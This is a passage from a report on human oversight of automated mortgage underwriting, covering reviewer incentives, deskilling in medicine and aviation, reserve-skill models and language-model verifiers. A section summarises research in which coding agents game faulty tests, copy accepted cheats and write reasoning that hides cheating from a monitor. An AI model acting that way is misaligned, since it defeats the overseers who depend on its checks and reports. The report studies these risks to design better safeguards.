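Checking the software's answer costs her another $10. When she finds an error, she redoes the file by hand, which is again worth $150. The software is wrong on 20% of files, so if she finds a share *q* of its errors, a check is worth an average of 0.2 × *q* × $150. That exceeds the $10 cost only if she finds more than a third of the errors.

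The table shows what two underwriters would do with this software and with an older version. They are equally good at working by hand, but one is much better at finding the software's errors.

| Underwriter | Older software, 70 of 100 right | Newer software, 80 of 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 80% of the software's errors | Uses the software and checks: 91.6 right | Uses the software and checks: 94.4 right |
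| Finds 25% of the software's errors | Works by hand: 90 right | Uses the software unchecked: 80 right |

The newer software improves the strong checker's work but makes the weak checker's worse. It is still less accurate than the weak checker working by hand, but she now gains $10 per file by relying on it, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the lost accuracy. She makes ten extra errors per 100 files, which cost the lender $50,000 if each wrong decision costs it $5,000.

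The change can also be sudden. The weak checker works by hand if the software gets 74 files right, but if it gets 76 right, she uses its work without checking it. A two-point improvement in the software therefore reduces her output from 90 correct files to 76. Huang and colleagues show that the change is more gradual if handing over work becomes more burdensome as workers hand over more of it, but some workers' output still gets worse.

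If the software improves until it gets 95 files in 100 right, even the strong checker stops checking, because a check is worth only 0.05 × 0.8 × $150 = $6 to her. The lender would still want her to check, because with $5,000 at stake, each check would save it an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $180.

Overrating the software makes this worse. If the weak checker believes the older version gets 80 files right, she will use it unchecked, and only 70 of her decisions will be right. Having too little time to do every file by hand can have the same effect.

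Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data from one clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician's diagnosis fully matched the experts' on about 17 of 38 cases without AI and 15 with it, but the clinician took about a third less time with AI. The theory predicts this kind of trade of accuracy for speed, but the result doesn't confirm it, because a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

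The lender in the example could give the weak checker more to gain from a correct decision. If a right decision were worth $400 more to her than a wrong one, she would go back to working by hand, which would be worth $330 to her, compared with $320 for using the newer software unchecked. The lender could also pay her for each check. Any payment above $2.50 would make her check, and she would get 84.5 files right instead of 80. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking makes more workers check, though the benefit depends on their ability. But a lender can often see only that a worker opened a bank statement, not whether she read it carefully.

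### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that the model didn't use or didn't process correctly. If she reads only the software's summary of Mr. Hale's file, she will see the same $9,000 income. To find out that he earns $7,000, she has to read the bank statements, get a tax record or call the restaurant, and she needs time to do so. She also needs the skill to recognize a problem, and that skill may fade if software does most of the work.

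The reviewer also needs to lose something both when she approves an applicant who defaults and when she refuses one who would have repaid. If the lender punishes her only for defaults, her safest choice is to refuse every doubtful applicant, but she will approve them if it rewards her only for loan volume.

Finally, a reviewer needs permission to disagree with the model and some assurance that disagreeing will make a difference. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI system's recommendations critically. The law can require an employer to have a person oversee the software, but she can do little if the employer ignores her findings.

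That may be what happened at the rating agency. After the agency rated a CDO, a separate surveillance team monitored it. The team used the same model as the analysts who had assigned the rating, but it made its own estimates of the quality of the underlying debts and how likely they were to default together, and it didn't have to win business from the banks. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the two teams' figures for 355 CDOs, using surveillance reports from within 180 days of the rating. The surveillance team rated the debts at least one step lower than the original analysts did in 36.8% of cases and at least one step higher in 9.9%.

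The surveillance team was also more accurate. The more its estimate of the risk of joint default exceeded the original one, the more likely the CDO was to be severely downgraded later. By the team's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA layer that failed the agency's own test for that rating. The team's warnings should have led the agency to review those ratings, but Griffin and Tang conclude that the agency seems to have ignored the warnings.

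## Do people keep the ability to check when software does the checking?

People who stop practicing a skill usually lose some of it, so an underwriter who has relied on software for years may do its job poorly when it fails. How quickly people lose skills in a real workplace is much less certain. The best-known study found a large decline among doctors within about three months, while a later one found none.

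*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation erodes operators' skills in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which often includes taking over when the automatic controls fail. But routine control kept the operator in practice. An experienced operator changes a setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around its target. After enough time watching a machine, an experienced operator loses this skill, and must then take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

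Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. The most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because operators so rarely need to intervene.

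Underwriters still get some practice at judging difficult files, because mortgage software refers those files to them. But they lose practice at finding a forged pay stub in an ordinary file that the software accepts.

### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen in late 2021. The centers then used it only on some days, which let the researchers measure how 19 experienced doctors performed without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, they found at least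 one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without the software. The 95% confidence interval for the decline is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not eliminate the decline.

Lost skill may not be the whole explanation. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, but a change in the patients or the pace of work could also have lowered detection both with and without the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. They also found no change in the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy.

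In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting blind spots. They called this "skill reallocation" and argued that it becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs for times when the software is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

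In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but mostly because the ones who tended to find fewer polyps did few of the later colonoscopies. The rise almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

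The trial could have missed a real decline, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five points. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. If so, an institution should worry more about the Polish result, because its staff must be able to work without the software as soon as it fails.

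In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one center in Japan for three years and found no decline in adenoma detection during colonoscopies done without the software. Doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which would hide a loss of skill. The group later wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the studies differ too much for definitive conclusions. The Polish study remains an important warning, but a hospital shouldn't use its six-point decline as a forecast.

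### Pilots flying by hand

Older evidence from aviation suggests that people keep some skills better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested pilots with different amounts of the automation switched off. According to Inside Science, the pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble when all the automation was off and they had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where to go next. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, gives the example of tracking the plane's position without a map display.

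*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes two further studies of airline pilots, both of which linked manual flying skill to recent practice. In one, which tested 126 randomly selected pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual precision approach better than total flying experience did. This doesn't prove that practice improved performance, since pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

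Underwriting resembles tracking a plane's position more than handling its controls, so the pilot studies give some reason to expect underwriters' skills to fade. But Gan and Gan's evidence of weaker unaided performance comes only from medicine and aviation, and the lending studies described earlier didn't test the same underwriters before and after they came to rely on software.

### How evidence from people and software adds up

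Gan and Gan ask how much checking skill an organization would keep if it planned ahead and weighed every cost. They measure skill with *d′* ("d prime"), a standard measure that takes account of both the bad files a reviewer catches and her false alarms, the good files she flags by mistake. False alarms matter because a reviewer could catch every bad file by rejecting everything.

*d′* compares the percentage of bad files a reviewer flags with the percentage of good ones. Each percentage corresponds to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and *d′* is the first position minus the second. For an underwriter who flags 50% of bad files and 5% of good ones, the positions are 0 and −1.645, so her *d′* is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Someone who flagged files at random would flag the same share of both kinds and score zero.

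With software to help her, the same underwriter flags 91.1% of bad files and still 5% of good ones, which raises her *d′* to 2.993. If she and the software draw on independent evidence, the squares of their *d′* scores add, because combining independent measurements adds their precision and *d′* grows with the square root of precision. Her own score squared is 2.71 and the combined score squared is 8.96, so the software contributes 6.25. Someone without her training would have a squared score of 0.25, which leaves 2.46 for her skill.

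Better software makes that skill less useful from day to day, because extra evidence helps less once the underwriter and the software together catch almost everything. Suppose 1,000 bad files arrive, the underwriter has 2 units of skill, and a course would give her a third. When the software is down, the course raises the number of bad files she catches from 442 to 563, but when the software is working and contributes 16 units, the course raises the number they catch together only from about 996 to 997.

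An organization that compares the cost of training with the errors it prevents will therefore pay for less training as the software improves. But some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable. In Gan and Gan's model, skill and software can also reinforce each other when the software is weak and the organization tolerates a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3%. If people and software share the same blind spots, adding their squared scores doesn't give the squared score of the two combined.

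### Better software, weaker reserve

Gan and Gan simulate an organization that can pay for training and set aside some routine work for its staff to do by hand. The organization loses 15% of its skill each period and bears the full cost of every missed error. Its software is out of service a fifth of the time, in long spells. The table shows the simulated outcomes when the software fails after a long period of working normally.

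| Quality of the software | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Moving from the worst software to the best raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the software works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% when it first fails. People with no specific training would detect about 13%, so the staff have almost no expertise left. The gap then closes because the organization starts retraining at once and the training takes effect in the next period. That may be optimistic for work that takes as long to learn as underwriting.

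The organization foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because the best software still lowers its expected cost, which includes the harm from missed errors. From the same starting level of skill, that cost falls from 1.835 units per period with the worst software to 0.701 with the best. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the share of errors the organization misses falls from 15.0% to 8.8%, but during outages the share rises from 23.0% to 41.3%.

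If an organization can't accept that, it can set a minimum, such as detecting at least half of all errors whenever the software fails. With the best software, this raises its cost by 0.106, or about 15%, to 0.807. That is still well below the cost of 1.203 with the middling software, so in the model, the organization does better by buying the best software and paying separately to maintain people's skill.

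A lender that sells its loans has less reason to do this. With the middling software, an organization that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. When its software fails, it detects 23% of errors instead of 50%.

### How much skill to keep in reserve

Training that starts when the software fails comes too late for decisions that can't wait until it takes effect. Lenders that ran short of human reviewers in 2020 had this problem. Gan and Gan work out how much skill an organization needs at the start to get through the period before training takes effect.

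Suppose the organization needs 1 unit of skill in each period, loses 10% of what it has each period, and must wait four periods for new training to add any. Its existing skill must last through the current period and the next three. If it starts with exactly 1 unit, it will have 0.729 in the last of these periods. To have 1 unit left by then, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. If training took eight periods, it would have to start with about 2.09.

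An underwriter needs 2.46 units of skill to catch half of the bad files unaided. If she has exactly that much when the software fails, her detection rate falls to about 41% by the fourth period. To stay at 50% or better throughout, she would need about 3.37 units at the start, enough to catch about 60%.

The 10% loss rate is only an example, and a lender would have to measure its own. The calculation also assumes that nobody regains skill during the outage, but underwriters who suddenly have to check every file by hand may improve quickly. The lender also needs a smaller reserve if trainees are due to finish soon.

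Accepting more false alarms can also make up for missing skill. In the simulation, when the best software first fails, an organization using it detects 21.5% of errors if it wrongly flags 5% of good cases. With the same people, it detects 50.6% if it wrongly flags 20%. A lender with 1,000 sound applications would then hold up 200 of them instead of 50.

Sometimes the decision can wait, or a separate check may still be working. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but noted that an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. Mortgage lending is usually more like a process that can be shut down, since a lender can postpone a closing while it repairs its software. If the outage lasts for months, or the applicants are businesses about to run out of money, delay amounts to wrongful refusal.

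### A practice rule for underwriters

Some regulators require practice rather than leaving it to the employer. Under the US rules Gan and Gan describe, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay on active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practice specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

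Counting activity is easier than measuring skill, but regulators may not count the right activity. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016 a government audit found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often they did. Three recent landings don't show whether a pilot can keep track of the plane's position without a map, which is closer to the skill that had faded in Casner and colleagues' tests.

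Like the reactor rules, a rule for underwriters could require a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. The practice should include ordinary files that the software would accept, because underwriters no longer read those closely. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar scheduled practice for doctors with the AI switched off, and separate audits of their work with and without it. A doctor who practices this way loses the software's help with that patient. A lender can avoid that loss by hiding the software's result until the underwriter has decided, so that each file still gets both checks.

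For the test, the lender could take 200 closed files that it has already verified and plant an error in 100 of them. One planted error might be a stated income that doesn't match the bank deposits, as in Mr. Hale's file. The underwriter reads all 200 without the software, and the lender calculates her *d′* from the errors she finds and the clean files she wrongly flags.

Using closed files also avoids a problem that Bainbridge noticed. Making the automatic system fail more often on purpose could keep operators alert, but they would then stop trusting it. Errors planted in a separate test don't make the software less reliable in daily work.

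The lender should then repeat the test on different files with the software switched on, and also score the software alone on those files. If the underwriter and the software together do worse than their separate scores predict, they may be relying on some of the same evidence, or she may be deferring to the software. Scoring the software on recent files can also reveal that it has become less accurate because the applications have changed, even if nobody has reported a fault.

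A single test is too imprecise to detect a decline in one underwriter's skill between periods. With 100 bad files and 100 clean ones, a 15% loss would lower her squared score by only 0.37, while the standard error of that score is about 0.8. The lender would need to combine results from about 40 underwriters to detect a loss of that size, or wait longer between tests.

Planted errors also test only whether people catch the kinds of mistake the lender thought to plant. But software may fail when the work itself changes, which leaves people with unfamiliar cases. An underwriter who finds every altered bank statement in the test might still not know how to judge a restaurant manager's pay stubs in the month when the restaurants close. The lender should therefore include some unfamiliar cases in both the test and the practice. Bainbridge recognized that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody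 has foreseen, and recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

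## What changes when the verifier is a language model?

The underwriting software of the 1990s judged whether a loan met the rules but left people to check the facts. Language models now do some of that checking. A model that reads bank statements may detect that Mr. Hale's deposits don't match the income on his application, which a scorecard could not do. But its answers are harder to audit than a scorecard's, and a second language model often makes the same mistakes as the first.

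### What lenders use them for

Rocket Companies, a large US mortgage lender, told investors in October 2025 about an AI agent that helps underwrite loans from mortgage brokers. According to its *RKT Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the agent verifies documents, confirms that the loan is eligible and summarizes tasks, cutting four hours of work to less than 15 minutes. This figure measures speed, on which Countrywide's pilot also did well.

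The Mortgage Bankers Association's *Examining Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Mortgage Through the Lens of Federal Law* reports that mortgage lenders are increasingly using AI that generates text or carries out tasks, across many of their operations. It adds that some definitions of AI also cover Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector, so a lender that says it "uses AI" may mean software from 1995.

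People still sign off on the loans. "Every loan requires a licensed loan officer and a licensed underwriter," a Rocket executive said (Inman, 2025). The same executive said that production staff could handle 63% more loans than two years earlier. If their hours haven't changed, each loan gets about 61% of the staff time it used to get. The software may have taken over only the typing and the collection of documents, in which case an underwriter can read as carefully as before. If it has also taken over some of the reading, the loan still meets the requirement for a licensed underwriter, even though the underwriter reads less of the file.

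The main reason to keep a person involved is that somebody has to answer for the loan. *Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that the federal licensing law for loan officers doesn't require a license for an AI loan officer, but that other laws and regulators still call for a responsible person. The Mortgage Bankers Association's white paper recommends human oversight, according to *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders* (Wolak, 2026). Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) makes lenders responsible for the AI they use, including their vendors', but its April text doesn't name any step that a person must perform. Freddie Mac's own framework took effect in March 2026, according to its *Guide Bulletin 2025-16* (2025). Some software companies also limit how their AI can be used. ICE Mortgage Technology's *The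 AI native mortgage* rules out using its AI for final decisions on approvals, pricing or disclosures.

If a rule requires a responsible person, an underwriter can satisfy it by signing the file. Whether she catches the model's errors depends on her time, skill and incentives, as it did with older software.

### What a scorecard could not read

A scorecard uses facts entered in fixed boxes. If an applicant missed several payments during an illness, the scorecard counts the missed payments, and the letter explaining them has no effect until a person reads it. A language model can read the letter and check for the underwriter whether its dates match the missed payments. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* mentions that language models are already used to remove race-related information from police reports and to find racial covenants in property records for legal review.

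This recovers soft information only if somebody wrote it down. The officer who found Mr. Hale vague about his duties didn't record that impression, so the model can't use it. A lender could ask officers to write notes now that software can read all of them. But officers who earn commission would probably learn which phrases get loans approved, as officers at the European bank learned which debts to leave out.

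A lender also cannot assume that reading more will improve decisions. The tests in which software outperformed underwriters used models that scored recorded facts, so they provide little evidence about software that interprets letters.

### The same file, a different answer

A scorecard gives the same file the same score every time, but a language model can reach different conclusions when it reads a file twice, because it usually picks each word at random from a weighted list of likely ones. Chang (2026), in *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model*, warns that this inconsistency limits lenders' audit trails and raises their risk of having to buy loans back.

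Using a language model as the verifier also makes errors harder to trace. When reviewers find a wrong figure, Fannie Mae may have the lender run the loan again with the right one. If a scorecard then gives a different answer, the new figure caused the change. A language model can give different answers to the same inputs, so the reviewer can't be sure what caused the change until she has also rerun the old figure several times.

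Staff could exploit the variation by resubmitting the same file until it passed, whereas officers at the European bank had to alter an applicant's income or debts to get a new rating. Suppose a model catches a forged pay stub on 80% of readings, and each reading is independent. Someone who submits the file four times has a 59% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.8⁴). Real readings by one model are less independent, so it would catch some forgeries nearly every time and miss others nearly every time.

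A lender can also use the variation by running each file several times and sending it to a person if the answers differ. It would need to keep every answer. *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline*, a National Mortgage Professional article about a vendor's guide, says lenders also need evidence of where each extracted figure came from, how someone validated it and whether a user changed it. The vendor benefits from this advice, but a reviewer would need such records to find where a mistake began.

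A model's written explanation may not give the real reason for its decision. It might write that bank deposits support Mr. Hale's stated income when it passed the file for some other reason. Vaid (2026) notes in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that written reasoning can omit the actual causes of a model's behavior, and so puts more weight on experiments that change one thing at a time. A lender can do the same by changing only the deposits, from $9,000 to $7,000. If the model still passes the file and gives the same explanation, the deposits were not the reason.

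Training can make explanations less reliable. Vaid describes earlier research in which developers rewarded coding agents partly according to a monitor that read their reasoning. When the pressure to satisfy the monitor was strong, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. Similarly, if a lender adjusts its model until reviewers stop objecting to the model's explanations, the model could keep making the same bad decisions and explain them more convincingly.

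### Asking a second model

It costs little to have a second model check the first one's work, but the check won't catch many errors if both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

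Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself, so it overrated models that were less accurate than it was.

More recent models also tend to make the same errors as one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On the same questions, their errors were more closely correlated (0.56) than those of three Gemini models from a single company (0.42).

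Suppose a lender uses two models with this pattern, each wrong on 8 of 100 files. If their errors were independent, the second model would correctly judge more than 7 of the 8 files that the first got wrong. Because they err together 7.7 times as often as independent models would, they share about 5 errors, and the second can catch only about 3 of the 8, or 38%. That is slightly less than the 40% of remaining errors that the reviewer had to catch to match the old result in the earlier example, where better software replaced an underwriter.

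Adding more models helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

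Some items being hard for everyone could explain at most a third of the shortfall in each of Kohli's three datasets, even with a finer measure of difficulty. The test treated whatever most of 100 people had chosen as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. People share errors too, but human annotators scored 5.8 votes on the same measure of independence, compared with 2.2 for the nine models.

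Models also share errors in other kinds of judgment. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge. None of these studies used mortgage files, so a lender would have to do its own test of the overlap, for example by checking which planted errors both models miss.

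A less capable model may add more independent evidence than another leading one. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of about 0.4 with each other, but only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent information. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three best models alone reached 93.3%. A lender might therefore do better to send files to a person when a small model disagrees than to give that model a vote. The small models were wrong on about a third of the cases, so there would be many false alarms.

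Shared errors also affect people who are wrongly refused. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Because the jobs were identical, many of those applicants may have been unsuitable for all of them. But if a model wrongly refuses Mr. Hale, applying to a lender that uses a different model may not help him much.

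### What happens after a check fails once

These calculations assume that the number of bad files stays the same whatever the check lets through. Vaid's experiments suggest that AI agents may submit more bad work after they see some of it accepted.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program could not pass. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

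Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) also cheated. In another, adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat partly as permission, but even a rejected one shows them how to pass the test.

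A mortgage agent could face a similar problem if a loan requires proof of income the borrower doesn't have. The honest response is to report that the file can't meet the condition. But if the agent can look up how other agents cleared the same condition, it may find one that accepted a letter without a supporting pay stub.

Suppose 1,000 files can't legitimately meet a condition, and a final check stops 95% of the improper clearances. The table applies Vaid's percentages to this case. Those percentages come from separate experiments on code, so the table illustrates the mechanism and doesn't forecast results for mortgages.

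| What the agents have seen | Share that cheat | Improper clearances attempted | Improper clearances that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% | 70 | 3 or 4 |
| A cheat that the reviewer almost always rejected | 34% | 340 | 17 |
| An accepted cheat | 94% | 940 | 47 |

The check is equally accurate in all three rows. A lender that monitors only the share of bad files it stops would see no change while the number getting through rose more than tenfold. It should also count the attempts, because a rise in rejected files can be an early warning even when no bad file gets through.

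Some agents cheated without a bad example to follow. Among agents working alone with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents working in teams with an empty record who weren't told this, only 4 of 68 cheated. Loan officers behaved similarly when they learned exactly what a scoring system checked.

The 94% figure comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. With gpt-5.6-terra, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A lender can't choose a model by brand alone, though, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

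Starting each file with a fresh agent may help. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, versus 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if the system hadn't endorsed the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record listed it as accepted.

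Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. To check income, a lender could similarly compare the agent's finding with a payroll record that the agent never received. Keeping accepted files from other agents until the lender has done this would also help, though the lender would lose some of the benefit of agents learning from one another.

### What AI can't find in the file

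Even an honest and accurate model can't find a fact that the file doesn't contain. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the simulation of food-assistance checks, estimates how much this matters. From October 2027, US states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of food benefits, which gives them a strong reason to correct mistakes before issuing benefits.

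The study compares three ways to choose what staff should recheck. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks the cases and staff search the riskiest for errors. In AI-only review, a language model reads every file and staff check only the discrepancies it flags. In combined review, staff check the flags first and then search the unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* starts with errors that auditors found in actual cases and assumes which ones AI could detect, without running a real language model. It also assumes that one flag in five is false, that checking a flag takes five minutes, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. Without a flag, it assumes that searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

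Of the 27 states and districts that began at or above 6%, AI-only review brought 19 below the threshold, risk-based review brought 25, and combined review brought 26. Where risk-based and combined review both succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much. Much of that difference comes from assuming that flags make errors quicker to check and easier to correct. If checking a flag takes ten minutes instead of five, the ratio falls to about four.

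AI-only review fell short in states such as Massachusetts because staff ran out of flags to check. A mistyped wage conflicts with the pay stub in the file, but nothing in the file may reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned. In the simulation, AI-only review succeeds in all 27 places if AI can also detect undisclosed income, but in only 14 if the set of detectable errors is narrower.

Ordinary review finds some of these hidden errors because the simulation generously gives reviewers a 50% chance of correcting everything in the part of the case they search, including income the applicant concealed. A reviewer who spends ten minutes reading the same documents would miss an undisclosed job for the same reason the AI did. The auditors whose findings supplied the data had interviewed the households again and collected new information. The advantage of ordinary review in the simulation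 is therefore realistic only if reviewers can look outside the file.

A flag about rent can also keep staff from finding a larger error, such as missing wages, because they don't review the rest of a flagged case. Another version of combined review, which lets them search the rest, brings all 27 places below the threshold but usually costs more.

### Forged documents and checks at the source

Applicants can use AI too. Underwriters have often caught forged documents because the details didn't agree, but generative AI makes it easier to produce a pay stub, a bank statement and an employer's letter that agree on every figure. Reading them more carefully, or having a second model read them, may then reveal nothing, so the lender has to get the facts from someone other than Mr. Hale.

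To verify income, a lender can ask a payroll company, the bank or the tax authority to send the record directly. Fannie Mae's underwriting software includes a service that compares applications with outside vendors' data, and its *Selling Policy Communications* lists a change to the employer-level income checks in April 2026. According to Fannie Mae's *Selling and Servicing Policy Archives*, the company clarified in June that lenders may be able to use a second tax form on which borrowers authorize the release of their tax information. In October it removed specific methods for verbal employment checks to give lenders more flexibility. A phone call is a good check only if the lender finds the employer's number independently, since a number on a forged letter may lead to the forger.

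A genuine record can still mislead. Suppose Mr. Hale says he earns $9,000 a month, but his tax record shows $84,000 for the year, an average of $7,000 a month. He may have lied, or he may have earned $6,000 a month through August and $9,000 a month after a promotion, which also totals $84,000. Software that treats the average as his monthly income would repeat Robodebt's mistake. Monthly payroll records would show which is true, unless the employer had helped him falsify them.

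Source checks also have gaps that people can learn. If a payroll service covers 70% of employers, a forger can claim to work for one of the other 30%. The lender can scrutinize applicants it can't verify this way, but that would delay many honest people who work for small restaurants.

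## Which safeguards preserved or restored judgment?

The safeguard with the best evidence is the old practice of checking an applicant's income against a record that neither the applicant nor the loan officer controls. Some evidence also suggests that lenders take more care when they bear their own losses. There is almost no evidence that rules requiring lenders to manage their models well, or to put a person in charge of them, work, partly because many of these rules are new.

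The table ranks the safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they work, which may differ from how useful they turn out to be. It leaves out random approval of refused applicants and required practice without software because there are so few examples of either in lending.

| Rank | Safeguard | Step it mainly serves | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income checked against outside records | Detect | Loans without proof of income did worse in the same places and years | Delays or refusals for people with irregular income |
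| 2 | Risk retention | Detect, by giving a motive to look | Commercial mortgages became more cautious after the rule | Higher interest rates |
| 3 | Reasons for refusal | Report | Many people find real errors when they see their own records | Small, but it reveals only errors about the applicant |
| 4 | Quality control samples with repurchase liability | Detect and repair | Defects and defaults fell, but for many reasons | Lenders refuse borderline applicants |
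| 5 | Restored underwriting of small-business loans | Detect | Too early to tell | Fewer small loans |
| 6 | Rules for models and lenders' AI | Detect and learn | Almost none | Staff time and paperwork |
| 7 | Required human oversight | Detect and repair | Mixed results for reviewers, none yet for the legal duty | Staff time and false reassurance |

### Checking income against an outside record

During the housing boom, a lender could approve Mr. Hale on his word that he earned $9,000 a month. After the financial crisis, Congress restricted this in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, whose ability-to-repay rule took effect on January 10, 2014. A lender must now make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay, using income or assets verified with reasonably reliable third-party records, such as tax transcripts or payroll statements. A borrower can sue over a violation for three years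 and can still raise it as a defense against foreclosure after that, so the lender has a reason to keep its evidence.

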